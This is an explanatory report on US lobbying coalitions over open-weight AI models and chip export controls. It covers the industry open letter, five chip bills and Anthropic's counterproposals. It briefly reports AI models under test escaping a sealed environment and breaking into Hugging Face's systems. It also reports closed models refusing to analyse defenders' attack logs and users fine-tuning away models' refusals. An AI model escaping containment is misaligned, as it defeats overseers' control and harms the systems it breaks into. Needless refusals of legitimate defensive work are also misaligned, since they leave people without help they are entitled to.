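# Lobbying Coalitions over Open-Weight AI Models and AI Chip Controls

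## What is being fought over: open weights, chip exports and chip tracking

Since 2023, American lobbying on artificial intelligence (AI) has centred on two policy disputes. One is about open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and alter. The other is about whether American firms may export the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, to which buyers, and whether the chips must include a way of showing their location. Chip designers, cloud companies, model developers, investors, trade associations, think tanks and safety groups have taken sides.

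Much of the argument is about motive. Critics of limits on open models point out that some companies asking for limits sell closed models, and advocates of chip controls point out that Nvidia, the most prominent opponent of controls, sells the chips. A company with a financial interest in a rule may still be right about it. To weigh these charges, a reader needs to know what releasing a model's weights does, who sells what to whom, and how the US government decides which chips can be exported.

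### Weights, and what happens when a developer releases them

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The finished weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

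The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of a licensed host, and customers send text in and get text back. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, ban a user, fix a fault for everyone at once, or retire the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without sending data to an outside company, usually without paying a fee, and can keep running it after the developer stops supporting it or goes bankrupt. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records, and someone else might do so to remove the model's refusals, which are stored in the same weights as everything else it learned. Researchers have removed most of the refusals from released models with small amounts of further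 training.

A developer cannot take back released weights. Deleting the download page doesn't remove existing copies, and a corrected version helps only users who choose to install it. This permanence is much of the appeal for users who worry that a supplier will raise prices or cut them off. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it works only against people who mean to obey it or whom a court can reach. "Open-weight" also promises less than "open-source", because the training data and code may stay private. Outsiders can then run and modify the model but can't rebuild it or see what it learned from.

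Rivals can copy some of a model's behaviour even when its weights are private. In distillation, they send the model many questions and train their own model on the answers.

Published weights are also hard to control through export rules, since US rules generally don't cover information that is already public. Chips are easier to police because they are physical objects that a few companies make and that customs officers can, in principle, count. This is one reason people worried about Chinese AI so often talk about hardware.

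### Chips, cloud and models

The AI business has roughly three layers. Chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD design and sell processors, which contract manufacturers make with machines from toolmakers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Cloud companies buy the processors, install them in data centres and rent out computing time. The largest, called hyperscalers, include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while smaller "neoclouds" specialise in renting out AI chips. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models by monthly subscription or per token (a fragment of a word). The layers overlap. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing time and sells models.

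The price of one layer affects how much customers have left to spend on the others. Economists call two products complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Suppose a firm spends $100 a month on an AI service, $40 for the model fee and $60 for the computing the model needs. If a comparable open-weight model appears, the fee falls to zero, and the firm still spends $100, all of it goes on computing. The computing seller's monthly revenue rises by two-thirds, from $60 to $100, without any change in its prices, and the model developer loses $40.

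The example assumes that the firm spends its saving on computing and that the model developer spends none of its fee on computing. If the firm keeps the saving, the seller of computing gains nothing. If the developer had been spending $25 of its $40 fee on chips and cloud time, sellers of computing as a group were already receiving $85, and the free model brings them $15 more, not $40. Free models should therefore favour the chip layer, but by less than the example implies, and not in every case. Cheaper computing also makes models cheaper to run and easier to sell, which gives developers their own reason to want plentiful chips.

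### How the United States licenses chip exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main legal authority for US controls on dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Export Administration Regulations put the act into effect, according to The Lobby News' summary, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences and imposes the penalties.

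BIS lists products by their technical characteristics and names the destinations that require a licence. Sellers apply by stating the quantity and the buyer. BIS consults other departments, including Defense, State and Energy, then refuses the licence or grants it, often with conditions. The rules still apply after the first sale, covering "reexport" from one foreign country to another and "in-country transfer" from one owner to another within the same country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also cover goods that a foreign company makes abroad with American technology.

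The main measure used to limit AI chip exports is total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores a little under 16,000. A second measure, performance density, divides that score by the chip's area to stop sellers from avoiding the limits with small, efficient chips that buyers then combine.

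Export licences may not lead to sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped as of that month.

The Commerce Department can do nearly all of this without asking Congress, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. An administration can reverse its predecessor's policies or its own, as the Trump administration did in December 2025 when it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* contrasts these changeable policies with controls that Congress writes into law, which only another law can undo. This difference explains much of the lobbying, because groups that have failed to persuade the White House have more use for a statute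 than companies that have succeeded.

The licensing system also had a gap. In January 2026, BIS did not regard cloud computing services as exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent time on one in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Commerce issued an interim rule against this practice in mid-November 2026.

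### Why chip measures travel in the defense bill

Most bills in Congress never become law. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy for the year, has passed every year for half a century and is awkward for a president to veto, so members try to attach unrelated measures to it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Donald Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted the military money. The Export Control Reform Act became law this way, as part of the defense act for fiscal 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

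The House and the Senate are each supposed to pass a version of the defense policy bill. Negotiators then settle the differences, and both chambers vote on the compromise before it goes to the president. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes this sequence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee have jurisdiction over chip exports, so their heads have a say over any chip measure in the final text. Much of the bargaining happens in private, and negotiators can add or drop a provision without a separate recorded vote. The administration typically lobbies for last changes at this stage, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland.

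### Five chip bills

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three of the five bills below, the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts, into the defense bill for fiscal 2027. None of the five had become law.

| Bill | What it would require |
|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Sellers seeking a licence to export advanced AI chips to a country of concern must certify that US customers had first refusal. |
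| AI OVERWATCH Act (2026) | Commerce must license every such sale individually and give Congress 30 days' notice before approving one. |
| Chip Security Act (2025) | Commerce must require advanced chips for export to carry a means of verifying their location. |
| MATCH Act (2026) | Commerce must restrict chipmaking tools for China, and extend US rules to allied suppliers if their governments do not match the limits within 150 days. |
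| Remote Access Security Act (passed by the House, 2026) | Commerce gains power to control foreign users' access to US technology over a network, where it finds a serious security risk. |

The stated purpose of the Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) is to give Americans priority in acquiring AI chips. The House text directs the Commerce Department to refuse any export application that lacks the required certificate. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*, sellers would have to give at least 15 business days' public notice. If no American buyer came forward, the exporter could still apply for a licence in the ordinary way.

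The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) goes much further. Its "countries of concern" are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any others the State Department designates from an existing list. The bill covers data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, and some slower ones with high density or fast memory. Before approving a sale to one of these countries, Commerce would have to certify to two committees that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that the sale would not harm the supply of chips to Americans. The bill would end all existing licences for such sales and require Commerce to refuse new ones until two weeks after it had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

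In June 2026 Representative Brian Mast offered a version of the text as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the working draft of the House defense bill. It would require Commerce to refuse all licences for chips that score 21,000 or more, a threshold above the H200 but below Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 the threshold drops to 4,800, which would cover new products that a company had slowed down for the Chinese market. Mast's text would also let Congress block an individual sale by joint resolution, but the resolution would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. It would exempt "trusted" American companies from some licence rules when they ship chips to their own data centres in most other countries, provided that they keep at least half of their computing power in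 the United States.

Reports differ on how long the ban on top chips would last. Lau and colleagues call it permanent, while Eastland says at least 18 months. Mast's text has no end date, but it lets Commerce revise the thresholds starting 24 months after the strategy reaches Congress. A shorter waiting period in the final text would explain both descriptions, but negotiators had not published that text when Eastland wrote.

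The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it, gives Commerce 180 days to require location verification, a form of chip tracking, on the chips it covers. One technique is to "ping" the chip: a server at a known place sends it a message, the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip is not in the country where the seller shipped it, or that it might be, but it gives no street address and does not identify the person using it. "Tracking" can also mean periodic on-site audits and inventories, which a 2025 House draft counts as security mechanisms. Huizenga's amendment to the 2026 defense print starts with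 an assessment of the possible methods.

The *MATCH Act* is meant to restrict exports of certain semiconductor manufacturing equipment and components, according to its House text. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill as introduced would ban sales to China of deep-ultraviolet lithography systems, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and name five Chinese chip firms as restricted. Its deadline for allies is aimed mainly at the Netherlands and Japan. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says this would close a gap that lets Chinese chipmakers buy from allied suppliers what American suppliers may not sell them. Negotiators later softened a ban on servicing machines already in China to a requirement for US permission.

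The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would add "remote access" to the activities that the 2018 act covers, but only where the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would therefore not stop any rentals by itself. The AI OVERWATCH Act has since gained its own remote access provisions.

None of the five bills restricts the release of open weights. That dispute has gone on mostly elsewhere, in state legislatures and federal agencies.

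### Three terms for self-interested politics

People on every side of these fights accuse one another of using public arguments for private gain, and three terms recur. The oldest is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps competitors out is worth a lot to each of a few established firms, but it costs each customer too little to be worth lobbying against. People who allege capture are claiming that the rule itself serves the firms at the public's expense.

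Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in US regulatory agencies, named the second idea in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American towns and counties banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The two groups did not need to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers could leave the public argument to them. Yandle's story does not imply that the Baptists were insincere, or settle whether Sunday closing was a good idea.

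Astroturfing is paid advocacy presented as a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens. Companies may lawfully pay people to argue for them, and many do so openly. Astroturfing is deceptive because it hides who paid, so a well-founded accusation needs evidence of both the payment and the concealment, not just evidence that the campaign suits a company.

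## The case for open weights and the companies that make it

The largest campaign for open weights is an open letter to US policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 25 companies and organisations publicly signed on 24 July 2026. Nvidia and Microsoft each put it online. Eight days earlier Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had released Kimi K3, a free model nearly as good as the best American ones, and the Trump administration was weighing a ban on Chinese open models. The signatories never name China or Moonshot, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. They ask Washington to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, to widen access to computing, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

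### What the signatories argue

The signatories' first argument is about access. A start-up, university or public agency can build on a published model instead of training its own, which can cost billions of dollars for the most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The signatories also want organisations to save money by keeping the most capable models for the hardest problems and using smaller, specialised ones for the rest. For example, a company that sent a million requests a month to a leading model at five cents each would pay $50,000. If nine in ten were routine and a small model could handle those at half a cent each, the bill would fall to $9,500.

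Much of that saving comes from using a smaller model, and closed developers sell small models too. Open weights also lower prices through competition. Any host with the hardware can sell access to the same open model, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it, whereas only the developer or a licensed host can sell a closed one. CNA reported that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir, a defence and data contractor, had publicly argued that open models running in customers' own data centres would help control costs. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Michele Catasta, president of Replit, which sells an AI service for building software, as saying that Chinese models could bring "some price pressure", which he thought everyone in the business would welcome.

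The signatories also expect open weights to create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications, so that the gains from AI aren't concentrated in a few companies. But if rivals can sell a developer's model for little more than it costs to run, the developer must recover its training costs some other way. Meta can draw on advertising revenue, and Nvidia, which releases the open Nemotron models, can draw on chip sales. Recovering those costs is harder for a start-up that sells only a model. The public spending on datasets and computing that the signatories request would partly address this problem, but they don't discuss how a company should finance a leading open model.

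The argument for customer control has the most recent evidence behind it. The signatories stress control over data and freedom from dependence on one provider. Customers of closed models had seen the risk of such dependence a month before the letter, when, according to Forlini, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market on security grounds. But holding the weights protects a customer better against a supplier than against a government. If Washington banned the use of a model, a law-abiding bank would have to stop using it even if the files were still on its servers.

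The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The original developer loses control of released weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their short concession omits how easily users can strip out refusals, as well as biological weapons, which feature heavily in the case for limits. Nvidia was more specific three days later, in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The company acknowledged attempts to weaken safeguards and repurpose models for cyberattacks, but maintained that "those risks are not unique to open systems".

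The signatories respond to these risks by arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. An example they did not cite occurred that month, when OpenAI models under test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Commercial closed models would not analyse the attack logs for Hugging Face because of their security restrictions, according to Axios. Hugging Face instead used a model it could run itself, which CNA reports was Chinese.

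The incident is good evidence that blanket refusals can hamper defenders at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence for open weights in general, because a closed developer could fix the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version. One episode also doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it is at least as likely that attackers gain more.

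The signatories also argue that relying on closed models alone is "not inherently safe", because such models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and a few heavily used ones become single points of failure. They say open weights allow many researchers to probe a model, find its faults and develop safeguards. They compare this to open-source software, where outsiders read the code and repair it.

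Part of that comparison holds. Researchers can run tests on downloaded weights that no developer would permit on its own servers, and they can repeat one another's work because the model doesn't change. But nobody can read billions of weights line by line, as programmers read source code. A software project can also push a repair to most of its users, which the developer of an open model can't do. If a thousand companies build on the same open model, they share its hidden flaws much as customers of a closed model do. The signatories hedge, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They demand more firmly that protections respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That puts the burden of proof on the regulator. People who worry about permanent release object that the weights will already be out by the time someone demonstrates the harm.

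The last argument defends distillation, which Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called the letter's one surprising note (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories describe distillation as a common way to improve, evaluate and validate models. A developer may well use it to make a small, cheap version of its own large model. The signatories want lawmakers to write targeted rules against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". That week Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The signatories don't say what makes distillation unlawful, or whether breaking closed developers' terms of service is enough. Those terms generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. This vagueness made the letter easier to sign for companies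 whose own models others might want to copy.

### From 25 signatures to more than 270

Willison writes that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter. Nvidia brought it to a wide audience when Jensen Huang, its chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft posted it the same day. Huang said that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", a position that would require closed-model companies only to tolerate open ones.

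The launch list included Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French model developer Mistral, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and two non-profits, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX were not on it. But Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he was glad to see the support, and Musk wrote that Huang was right.

Reports differ on whether OpenAI signed, largely because reporters checked the list at different times. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not signed at launch, as did *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published early on the afternoon of 24 July. But Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined San Francisco, 24 July, and published the next day, named OpenAI among 32 signatories. TechRadar published *OpenAI quietly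 signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* on 25 July. OpenAI therefore signed within about a day of the launch. Axios reports that OpenAI and Google signed during the weekend, which began on the 25th.

Google had signed the joint letter by 27 July, according to Raymond (2026), *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名*, a Japanese news report. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that he was "very happy to support this on behalf of Google" and cited its open-weight Gemma family, in remarks carried by the brokerage Webull. Raymond also lists xAI, Musk's AI business, but the later list has SpaceX instead, so these may be one signature under two names. The earliest report of Amazon's signature is Willison's, from 2 August.

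| Date (2026) | Signatories | Names reported by then | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir | Nvidia |
| 24–25 July | 32 | OpenAI, Cisco, GitHub | Xinhua |
| 27 July | about 50 | Google, xAI | Raymond |
| 2 August | 235 | Amazon | Willison |
| 3 August | more than 270 | SpaceX | Microsoft |

Anthropic was still not on the list when Microsoft gave its count for 3 August.

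The 270 signatories are not all independent of one another. Microsoft owns GitHub, IBM owns Red Hat and Databricks owns Neon, and all six signed. Andreessen Horowitz also signed, as did companies it has invested in, including Mistral, Replit and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Although the letter is about American leadership, by August its signatories also included SAP and Siemens of Germany, Nokia of Finland, Sakana AI of Japan and Lenovo of China.

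On 27 July Nvidia followed up with the Open Secure AI Alliance, an organisation built around the cybersecurity argument for open models. Its founding members included Musk's SpaceXAI and the model developer Thinking Machines. The alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

### Earlier versions of the coalition

In December 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance to promote open AI development, with more than 50 founding members. Several of them, including Dell, Hugging Face, ServiceNow and the Linux Foundation, signed the 2026 letter on its first day. Other members included Cornell, Yale, Berkeley, the University of Tokyo, NASA and the physics laboratory CERN. Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel joined, but Nvidia and Microsoft, by then OpenAI's main backer, did not. The organised case for openness came mostly from universities and companies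 trying to catch up with the leaders in 2023, but by 2026 the leading chip company and one of the largest cloud companies were hosting it.

Meta supplied the best-known corporate argument in between. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1, then the strongest American open model. He opened with Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed versions of Unix, and predicted that open models would do the same in AI. The essay contains many of the arguments in the 2026 letter, including lower costs, control over data and safety through outside scrutiny. Zuckerberg was franker than the later signatories about his company's interest. He wrote that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away costs it little, and that it did not want to build its products on a rival's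 closed system, as it had been forced to do on Apple's phones. On China, he argued that spies could probably steal closed weights anyway, and that a closed approach would mainly deprive American start-ups and universities of the models.

Andreessen Horowitz based its case on the interests of small companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, also from July 2024, the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups, which had no lobby of their own in Washington. Open models fit this agenda because a small company can build on them without a large company's permission. That November the two men were joined by the leaders of one of the biggest technology companies, Microsoft's Nadella and its president, Brad Smith, in a statement asking policymakers to protect start-ups' freedom to choose among models, including open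 ones. According to The Indian Express, more than 200 start-ups calling themselves the Little Tech Association wrote to Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, two days before the 2026 letter. They argued that an outright ban on foreign models would weaken young American companies and give the largest companies a monopoly.

Researchers started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025, and it focused more on research than on price. Its supporters included the Stanford professors Christopher Manning and Percy Liang, the head of the non-profit laboratory Ai2, and Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. They argued that academic AI depends on open models. One popular line of research, in which a model learns from answers that a program can check, relied largely on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good and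 available.

The project's figures indicated an American decline. Early in 2024, Chinese models were the starting point for 10 to 30 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. By August 2025, Qwen alone accounted for more than 40 per cent, and Llama had fallen from nearly half in autumn 2024 to 15 per cent. These figures count uploads and are a poor measure of how much the models are used, but the direction is clear enough. According to the project, Meta had been competing alone against five Chinese laboratories, and a note added in November 2025 described Meta's priorities as changing.

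The supporters' remedy was to fund several American laboratories devoted to open models, each with at least 10,000 leading chips. They warned that spreading the money over many small projects would fail. The 2026 letter includes a vaguer request for public investment and omits the earlier demand for openness about training data.

### Who signed, and what they disagree about

Academics and non-profits need openness to do their work. Researchers can't say much about why a model behaves as it does without inspecting it, and they may need the training data as well as the weights. These groups founded much of the earlier movement, but few of them appear on the 2026 list. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its training data, signed, as did Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. No university signed, and neither did Ai2. They didn't necessarily oppose it, since organizers may have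 sought signatures mainly from companies.

Start-ups such as Replit and Perplexity mostly buy models or build on them, and want cheap supply and a choice of suppliers. Mistral, Reflection and Arcee, also start-ups, make open models, so they want customers and some protection from rules written for bigger companies. Sellers of chips and computing time gain if more organisations run their own models, as the complement arithmetic suggests. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Amazon and the neocloud CoreWeave all signed. Investors hold stakes across these groups. Palantir and Defense Unicorns sell to the military, whose secure networks often have no connection to an outside company's servers, so they value models that the customer can install there.

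Supporters of open weights disagree about Chinese models. Catasta of Replit says a ban would "create an awful precedent", and in early tests his company found Kimi K3 "pretty exceptional" at design. Huang has called Chinese open models "excellent". The ATOM Project's supporters see the popularity of these models as the problem. They cite fears of hidden backdoors, insecure generated code and censored answers, and compare cheap Chinese releases to the dumping of subsidised exports. They propose to outbuild the Chinese laboratories rather than shut them out. A ban limited to Chinese models would remove some of the strongest free rivals to American open models, but the American developers Arcee and Reflection still signed at launch.

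According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models before it signed the letter. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" but stopped short of saying he opposed a ban. All these companies could sign the letter because it opposes only "premature" restrictions and leaves China out, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company would do about Kimi K3.

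China's president, Xi Jinping, also made a case for openness. A week before Huang's post, Lichtenberg notes, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should cooperate and should not overstretch the idea of national security. His argument against restriction sounds much like the American companies' argument.

### Critics who say "open" changes too little

Some people who object to the letter do not want fewer open models. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), the researchers David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation that runs the messaging app Signal, examined what openness gives people in practice. They found that, depending on the release, outsiders may be able to inspect, reuse and extend a system. But they argued that this does not produce competition or democratic control by itself, because building and running AI also takes data,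 human labour, software frameworks and enormous computing power, which a few companies dominate. Openness can even strengthen a company's position, because the company can absorb improvements made by outsiders who build with its tools and hire people already trained on its system. The three also warned that companies were using open source's good reputation to win lighter regulation.

Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) makes a similar argument about the letter. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, defines an open-source AI system as one released with its training code, detailed information about its data, and freedom to use it for any purpose. Most open-weight releases don't meet this definition. For example, Zuckerberg called Llama open source, but its licence required the very largest companies to seek Meta's permission.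 Truthout adds that releasing weights discloses nothing about the workers, many in poorer countries, who label data and moderate content for low pay, and gives those workers no say. Governments and companies can also adapt the models to monitor and classify people.

The signatories have a fair reply to criticism of the label, since they defined "open weight" and used it almost throughout. But their opening paragraph is about the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, and they rely on that history to claim that openness makes systems safer, which is the claim for which the missing code and data matter most.

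The effect of open weights on corporate power is harder to judge. A closed model needs the same chips and data centres as an open one, so keeping weights private does not reduce the power of Nvidia or the large cloud companies, and it gives the model's developer power as well. A university that can move a model between clouds or onto its own machines has more bargaining power than one that must accept the developer's terms. Truthout concedes part of this, including that researchers in poorer countries gain some real independence when they adapt models to local languages. But this argument applies only to models, not to chips or cloud computing. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which Truthout says dominate those markets, all signed the letter, and if Washington paid for the computing access that the letter requests, much of the money would go to them.

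## The case for testing and limiting dangerous models, open or closed

The signatories of the July industry letter conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. People who want tests before release argue from this that a developer has to look for dangerous abilities beforehand, because it can neither recall a published model nor stop users from training away its refusals. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), adds that nobody can limit how often a model runs on someone else's hardware.

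The loss of control matters most if a model can do serious harm and helps attackers more than defenders. In software, defenders have a decent chance, because a company that uses a model to find a hole in its program can send a repair to millions of machines within days. Defending against biological attacks may be harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that capable models could help someone turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly and with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. People have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to hundreds of millions of others, and having the same model as the attacker shortens only some of those steps.

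Mishcon de Reya calls the security argument sound in principle but says that public evidence about today's models is incomplete. The firm thinks the argument becomes much stronger once models consistently beat human experts at offensive hacking. It reads a recent evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute as showing that how close a model's dangerous abilities are to the frontier matters more than whether its weights are open.

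Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, and suggested staged release and controlled access for researchers instead. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), wanted critics to measure marginal risk, the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with search engines and other existing tools. They found too little research to estimate it for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their work predates much stronger models, and a lack of evidence of harm does not show that open models are safe. Both papers give a reason to test models instead of judging them by whether they are open.

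### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

Anthropic was the most prominent company missing from the industry letter, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei's reply, a statement on Anthropic's website, is the fullest account of the company's position on open weights.

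His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such a government publishes its weights, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. He is less worried that criminals or terrorists might use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that a model might behave in ways its developer did not intend. For these risks, he thinks open weights may be more dangerous than closed ones, because developers can't monitor or recall them.

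This ranking explains why he rejects the ban some US officials were considering on American companies using Chinese open models. He argues that it would not slow the Chinese army, and would not stop terrorists because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledges that it would shield American AI companies from competition, but says "that has never been my goal". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

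He proposes three measures instead. He says the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. He relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. China makes few advanced chips of its own, so he argues that without American chips it can't train models that surpass American models.

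The government should also act against "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation, or training on another model's answers, takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers partly escape the chip limits. Amodei thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

Finally, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. In a June essay, Amodei had compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

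Testing would be least effective against the kind of model that started the July dispute. If Moonshot published a successor to Kimi K3 without testing it, Washington could forbid Americans to use it, but as Amodei has explained, that wouldn't stop an attacker. He accepts that tests would have to be global to be effective, so Beijing would have to agree. He thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons is possible because it would serve China too. Without an agreement, an American testing law would mostly govern American developers. And if Chinese developers are only months behind, keeping a dangerous American model closed would delay the danger by only months. That might be long enough to repair software, but not to stockpile vaccines. Mishcon de Reya similarly says that closed weights may gain time without changing the long-term outcome.

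Amodei agrees with much of the industry letter, including its claims about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He also accepts its call for targeted rules on distillation. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants tests to settle both points.

The same test could still have different consequences for open and closed models. Suppose a model can give real help with a dangerous virus. Its developer might pass by offering the model behind filters that catch such requests. If the developer wanted to publish the weights, the tester would have to assume that someone would remove the safeguards, and the model might fail. Mandatory testing could therefore work as a ban on publishing the most dangerous models, unless developers learn to build safeguards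 that users can't remove. Amodei says some methods look promising, including modular training, which Anthropic has researched with AE Studio. Testing wouldn't affect most open models if the government drew the line where he suggests. Mishcon de Reya calls an exemption for smaller developers the right structure, but doesn't want AI companies to set the thresholds alone.

### Does anyone want a ban?

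OpenAI and Google signed the industry letter, but both keep their strongest models closed and publish weaker ones. Signing didn't commit them to oppose testing, since the letter objected only to "premature" restrictions. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international standards body to set protocols for new models, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. OpenAI also published a framework for federal regulation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that the framework's provisions for overriding state law were far more complete than its methods for measuring risk.

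Safety non-profits have argued less about openness than about who checks the developers. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government must check them at first, because no independent market for this work exists. It suggests that private assessors could take over gradually, with government approval.

Security officials worry mostly about China. Amodei quotes Vice President JD Vance and the intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment to support his fears, but both passages are about rival countries' progress in AI, not the release of weights. The proposal to ban Chinese open models came from inside the administration, not from Anthropic or the safety groups.

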